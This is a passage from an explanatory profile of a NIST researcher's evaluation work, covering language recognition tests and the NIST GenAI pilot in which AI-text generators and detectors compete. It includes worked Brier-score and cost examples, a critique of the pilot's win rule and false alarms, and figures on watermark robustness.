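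NIST kept the sequestered format. Lee was second author, after Godil, on *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (2021). The 2020 test covered 37 activities, according to its evaluation plan (NIST, 2020). Lee was first author on the next plan, *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021). It included places unknown to the developers and "surprise" activities, which make it harder to succeed by preparing for a fixed list.

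### Recognizing languages

Since 1996, NIST has tested software that identifies spoken languages. Lee was first author of both the plan and the results paper for the 2022 round, working with colleagues at NIST, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Department of Defense. Sixteen teams from 13 countries made 65 valid submissions.

*The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Lee, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on 14 languages and varieties spoken in Africa, including Zulu, Tigrinya, three kinds of Arabic and two kinds of South African English. Some have little recorded speech available for training. The test set had 26,473 clips from telephone calls and broadcasts, each with about 3 to 35 seconds of speech. Each system gave every clip 14 scores, one per language.

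NIST combined the two kinds of error into a cost:

cost = P × miss rate + (1 − P) × false alarm rate

P is the assumed probability that a clip is in the target language. NIST calculated a system's cost at P = 0.5 and P = 0.1, divided each by the cost of a system with no information about the clip, and averaged the two results. Suppose a system misses 10% of targets and has a false alarm rate of 2%. Its costs are 0.06 and 0.028. A system with no information would do best by always giving the lower-cost answer, for costs of 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing gives 0.12 and 0.28, so the final score is 0.20.

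Lee and her co-authors analyzed the main entries of 14 teams, leaving out two that had not described their systems properly. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.73 when teams could train only on a specified set of data. Seven teams also entered a version that allowed any training data, and six did better there.

The systems most often confused related languages or varieties with one another: the three kinds of Arabic, the two kinds of English, and five southern African languages, including Zulu and Xhosa. Zulu and Xhosa were the hardest to detect overall, and Oromo and Tigrinya the easiest.

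This ranking may partly reflect the recordings. The Oromo and Tigrinya clips all came from one collection of broadcasts in Ethiopia, and systems generally did better on broadcasts than on telephone calls. The systems may have recognized the sound of that collection as well as the languages. They also did better on longer clips, but for the leading system Lee and colleagues found little further improvement beyond 15 to 20 seconds of speech.

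## The NIST GenAI program, 2024 to 2026

NIST launched its generative AI program, NIST GenAI, in April 2024. According to THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program*, it was part of the government's response to an executive order President Biden had issued six months earlier, which called for standards for detecting AI-generated content. The program tests generators, which produce content, and detectors, which judge whether a person or an AI made it. NIST started with text and planned to add images, audio, video and code.

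In slides for a July webinar, NIST (2024) divided the work into stages. The first covers whether anyone can tell AI content from human content, and the second covers whether readers believe the content. Later stages might cover whether it is true.

Lee was first author of the April 2024 plans for both generators and detectors, and last of six authors on the main report of the results, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025). The report gives results only for software, although a comparison with human judges had also been promised in the webinar slides.

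### How the pilot worked

The pilot used 45 topics, each with about 25 news articles. Generators had to summarize the articles on a topic in at most 250 words, for a supervising analyst who would base decisions on the summary. NIST also had four human summaries of every topic. Detectors received the summaries without the articles, so they could not check for factual errors or copied sentences.

Each new test included every summary from the earlier tests and added more. NIST produced all the AI summaries in the first test, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Generator teams then summarized ten topics for the second test and all 45 for the third.

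| Test set | Human summaries | From NIST's two models | From generator teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 0 | 104 |
| 2 | 100 | 160 | 270 | 530 |
| 3 | 180 | 288 | 1,215 | 1,683 |

This design was meant to let both sides adapt between rounds. Generator teams could see how well their summaries had evaded detectors and change their systems, and detector teams could see how well they had identified generated summaries and do the same.

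Although 172 entities registered, only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part, and four teams did both. One team was from government, and the rest were from companies and universities. Three generator teams returned for their second round, and six detector teams remained by the third. NIST identifies the teams only by codes, such as 18126.

### Brier scores and the rule for winning

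NIST split the Brier score, which it reports alongside AUC, into one score for AI texts and one for human texts. If p is the detector's score for a text, they are:

BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts

BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

Both range from 0, the best, to 1. A detector that gives every text 0.5 gets 0.25 on each. In the five-score example from the opening section, suppose that the targets, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, are AI texts, and the non-targets, with 0.7 and 0.2, are human:

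BrierT = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.07

BrierN = (0.7² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.265

This detector does well on AI texts but slightly worse than a constant 0.5 on human texts. If AI and human texts are equally common, its overall Brier score is the average of the two, about 0.17. If only one text in ten is AI-written, BrierN gets nine times the weight of BrierT and the overall score rises to 0.25, about the same as a constant 0.5.

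Lee and Iyer counted a detector submission as beating a generator submission if the detector's AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. The example detector has an AUC of 0.83 and a BrierT of 0.07, so it wins, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would classify one of the two human texts as AI-written.

The rule allows this because it sets no limit on BrierN. A detector that gave every AI text 0.99 and every human text 0.98 would have a perfect AUC and would also win, although it would rate every human text as almost certainly AI-written. The submission that gave every summary a 1 failed only because its AUC was exactly 0.5.

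False alarms are a serious problem for anyone who might use a detector on students or job applicants. Iyer and colleagues report BrierN separately, and some first-round submissions scored close to 1, the worst possible value. They warn that treating such a detector's score as a probability would cause many false positives. The win rates measure how well detectors caught AI text, so a detector with a high win rate may still be unsafe to use because of false alarms.

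### What the detectors caught

The pilot report concludes that some generators could deceive most detectors, and that some detectors could catch text from almost all generators. The clearest success came from a company with the code b3cd9, which made only one submission in the last round. Its detector had an AUC above 0.995 and both Brier scores below 0.0125 against 26 of the 50 generator submissions, including GPT-4's. It raised very few false alarms, so its success did not depend on the gap in the win rule.

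Other detectors were much less consistent. In the first round, one submission from an academic team separated GPT-4's summaries perfectly from human ones. Another submission from the same team gave almost every summary a score of zero and so missed all of GPT-3.5's.

The same detector could also be excellent against one generator submission and useless against another. In the last round, one detector from team 18126 caught nearly every summary in seven submissions from a company coded 87a8c, but missed nearly all of those in two others from that company. An overall win rate therefore poorly predicts how a detector will do on a particular generator's text, and users often don't know which generator produced the text they are checking.

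GPT-4 was not clearly better than GPT-3.5 at evading detection. The differences in AUC and BrierT were not statistically significant. However, the first test had only 24 summaries from GPT-3.5, which could not process the articles for four of the ten topics.

The report does not analyze the quality of the summaries. NIST's software compared them with the source articles, but the published results cover only detection. A generator could in principle have fooled detectors with text that analysts would not want to use.

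### Did detectors improve?

Detectors won 52% of their contests in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third. AUC scores also rose from round to round, and Iyer and colleagues took this as a sign that detectors had generally improved, while acknowledging that the test sets were different. The rounds differed in several other ways too:

| Round | Detector teams | Detector submissions | Of these, from team 18126 | Generator submissions tested | Detector win rate |
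|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 47 | 29 | 56% |
| 3 | 6 | 161 | 92 | 50 | 76% |

(The generator figures include NIST's two models, and the 161 detector submissions include one from NIST.)

Team 18126 made 16% of the detector submissions in the first round and 57% in the last. Since the overall win rate counts every submission, it increasingly reflected that team's results. The loss of five teams probably matters less, because at least two of them were among the better ones in the first round.

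The generators changed even more. Company 87a8c made 17 of the 21 new generator submissions for the last test, and its summaries made up 59% of the test's AI text. If these were easy to detect, the win rate would have gone up without any progress in detectors. Some evidence suggests they were. The seven submissions that team 18126's detector caught were all from the company's second round, and the two it missed were from its first. However, these are extreme cases that the report singled out, and some of the company's newer submissions fooled other detectors.

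Familiarity may also have helped. Nearly a third of the summaries in the last test had already appeared in the second. Teams never received the correct answers, but they could tune their systems through repeated submissions, as in the first phase of the 2019 video competition.

The best evidence of real improvement is b3cd9's results against GPT-4, because they compare the same team against the same generator. Its AUC rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the last, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.006. However, the last test used 180 GPT-4 summaries, including the original 40.

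Some detectors probably improved, but the rise from 52% to 76% doesn't measure how much they improved. Running the first-round detectors on the last test set would give a much fairer comparison. Iyer and colleagues left a more detailed analysis of individual submissions and topics to a later publication.

### What Lee has said about generative AI

Lee's fullest public statements on generative AI are in the slides for her March 2025 talk with Hari Iyer. The slides state that the views are the authors' own and do not represent those of NIST or the US government. They don't show which speaker made which point.

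Lee and Iyer said they wanted AI to be at least as effective as people at producing content, to improve quality of life, economic growth and efficiency. They also said detectors were important for guarding against the technology's negative consequences. In their view, generators and detectors each have to improve as the other does, so measuring the gap between them is useful.

They did not claim that the pilot had measured this gap realistically. They ran it to learn enough to design a larger study that could. They were still fairly positive about the results, reporting that detectors appeared to do well on all but a handful of generator submissions. They also warned, as described in the opening section, against assuming that the results would carry over to real use.

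Lee and Iyer named two practical obstacles in their talk. Privacy, copyright and policy restrictions make it hard to get representative data, and they wanted more developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to take part. Without those developers, a test can easily fall behind the technology. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old by the time of the talk.

The July 2024 webinar slides mostly cover the program's aims and procedures. Lee takes no position in either set of slides on how governments should regulate AI or whether they should require labels on AI content.

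### Later challenges

NIST has since announced several more tests, but most have not produced results.

| Challenge | Lee's documented part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image pilot (2025) | Last of five authors of both plans | No results; a 2026 image challenge is "upcoming" |
| Code pilot (2025–26) | Second of four authors of the plan | Both rounds closed; no workshop date |
| Text challenge (2026) | Last of three authors of the 2025 plan | Listed as ongoing; no dates for the main phases |
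| Image watermark challenge (2026) | None stated beyond leading the program | Listed as ongoing; evaluation plan still to come |
| Deepfake challenge (2026) | None stated beyond leading the program | No schedule or results |

Information on the status of the image, text and watermark challenges comes mainly from the program's home page, where NIST also lists an audio challenge as upcoming.

The image pilot followed the same pattern as the text pilot. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) limited it to images made entirely by AI, excluding photographs that people had only resized or sharpened with AI tools.

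*2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot)* (Fontana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the code pilot, which has no detectors and is meant to measure how well AI writes unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. If a function should add two numbers, a test using only 2 and 2 will miss a faulty version that multiplies them, because both give 4, but a test using 2 and 3 will catch it. NIST therefore scores both how much of the code the tests run and whether they find errors in incorrect versions. NIST's *GenAI* page for the code challenge lists 13 March 2026 as the date for preliminary results from the second round.

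In *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Seo, Iyer and Lee (2025) added a role for "prompters", who write instructions to get both accurate text and misleading but persuasive text from generators. According to NIST's *GenAI* page for the text challenge, the misleading texts can help train detectors to recognize them. Detectors must also predict what proportion of the public would believe each text.

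The revised plan (NIST, 2026) fixes some of the pilot's weaknesses. NIST itself will run the teams' software on sequestered texts, as it did with videos in the later activity detection tests. It will also run standard models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families for comparison. This partly meets Lee and Iyer's wish for frontier models, even if the models' developers don't enter. But only American models are allowed, so the results won't show how well detectors work on text from foreign models.

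NIST also changed what counts as success for a generator. In the pilot, an AUC below 0.5 was a good result because it meant a detector rated AI text as more human than human text. One generator submission lowered a detector's AUC to 0.008. The target is now an AUC close to 0.5, because NIST considers such extreme reversals an artifact rather than evidence of human-like writing.

The rules for scoring believability are less clear. On the challenge page, a detector does well if its predictions match what readers actually believe, but in the February 2026 plan, it does well if it gives misleading texts low believability scores. These standards conflict when a misleading text is convincing. If 80% of readers would believe a false story, a prediction of 0.8 scores well under the first standard and poorly under the second.

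The February plan scheduled the main phases to end by 30 October 2026. NIST later moved the practice round from May and June to September and October, and removed the dates for the main phases. Its program page gives October as the launch date but describes the practice submissions as available "soon".

The deepfake challenge uses faces of people who don't exist. NIST keeps these images realistic while altering them to fool detectors, and also swaps faces and bodies. To explain why harder tests are needed, NIST's *GenAI* page for the challenge cites a finding that detectors' performance drops by 45% to 50% from academic tests to real use.

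### The problem of edited text

One objection to AI-text detection is that a little editing can defeat it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports figures for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its text to make detection easier. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (tokens are words or parts of words). When a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%.

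Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are watermarked AI text and students wrote 900 themselves. At those rates, the detector would flag about 80 AI essays and 9 human ones. If the students who used AI changed a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 AI essays and the same 9 human ones, so about a third of the flagged essays would be human-written.

The detectors in NIST's pilot did not rely on a watermark, so these figures don't apply to them directly. The pilot's results can't resolve the objection either, because they rest on the assumption that each summary was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Iyer and colleagues listed this assumption as a limitation and recommended studying text that people and AI write together.

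The 2026 text challenge still has only the two categories, but generator teams can build extra processing into their systems. A team could have software reword its text, and NIST could measure how many detectors still caught it. This would test automatic rewriting but not a student's own edits. The watermark challenge will test both embedding and detection, but only for images.
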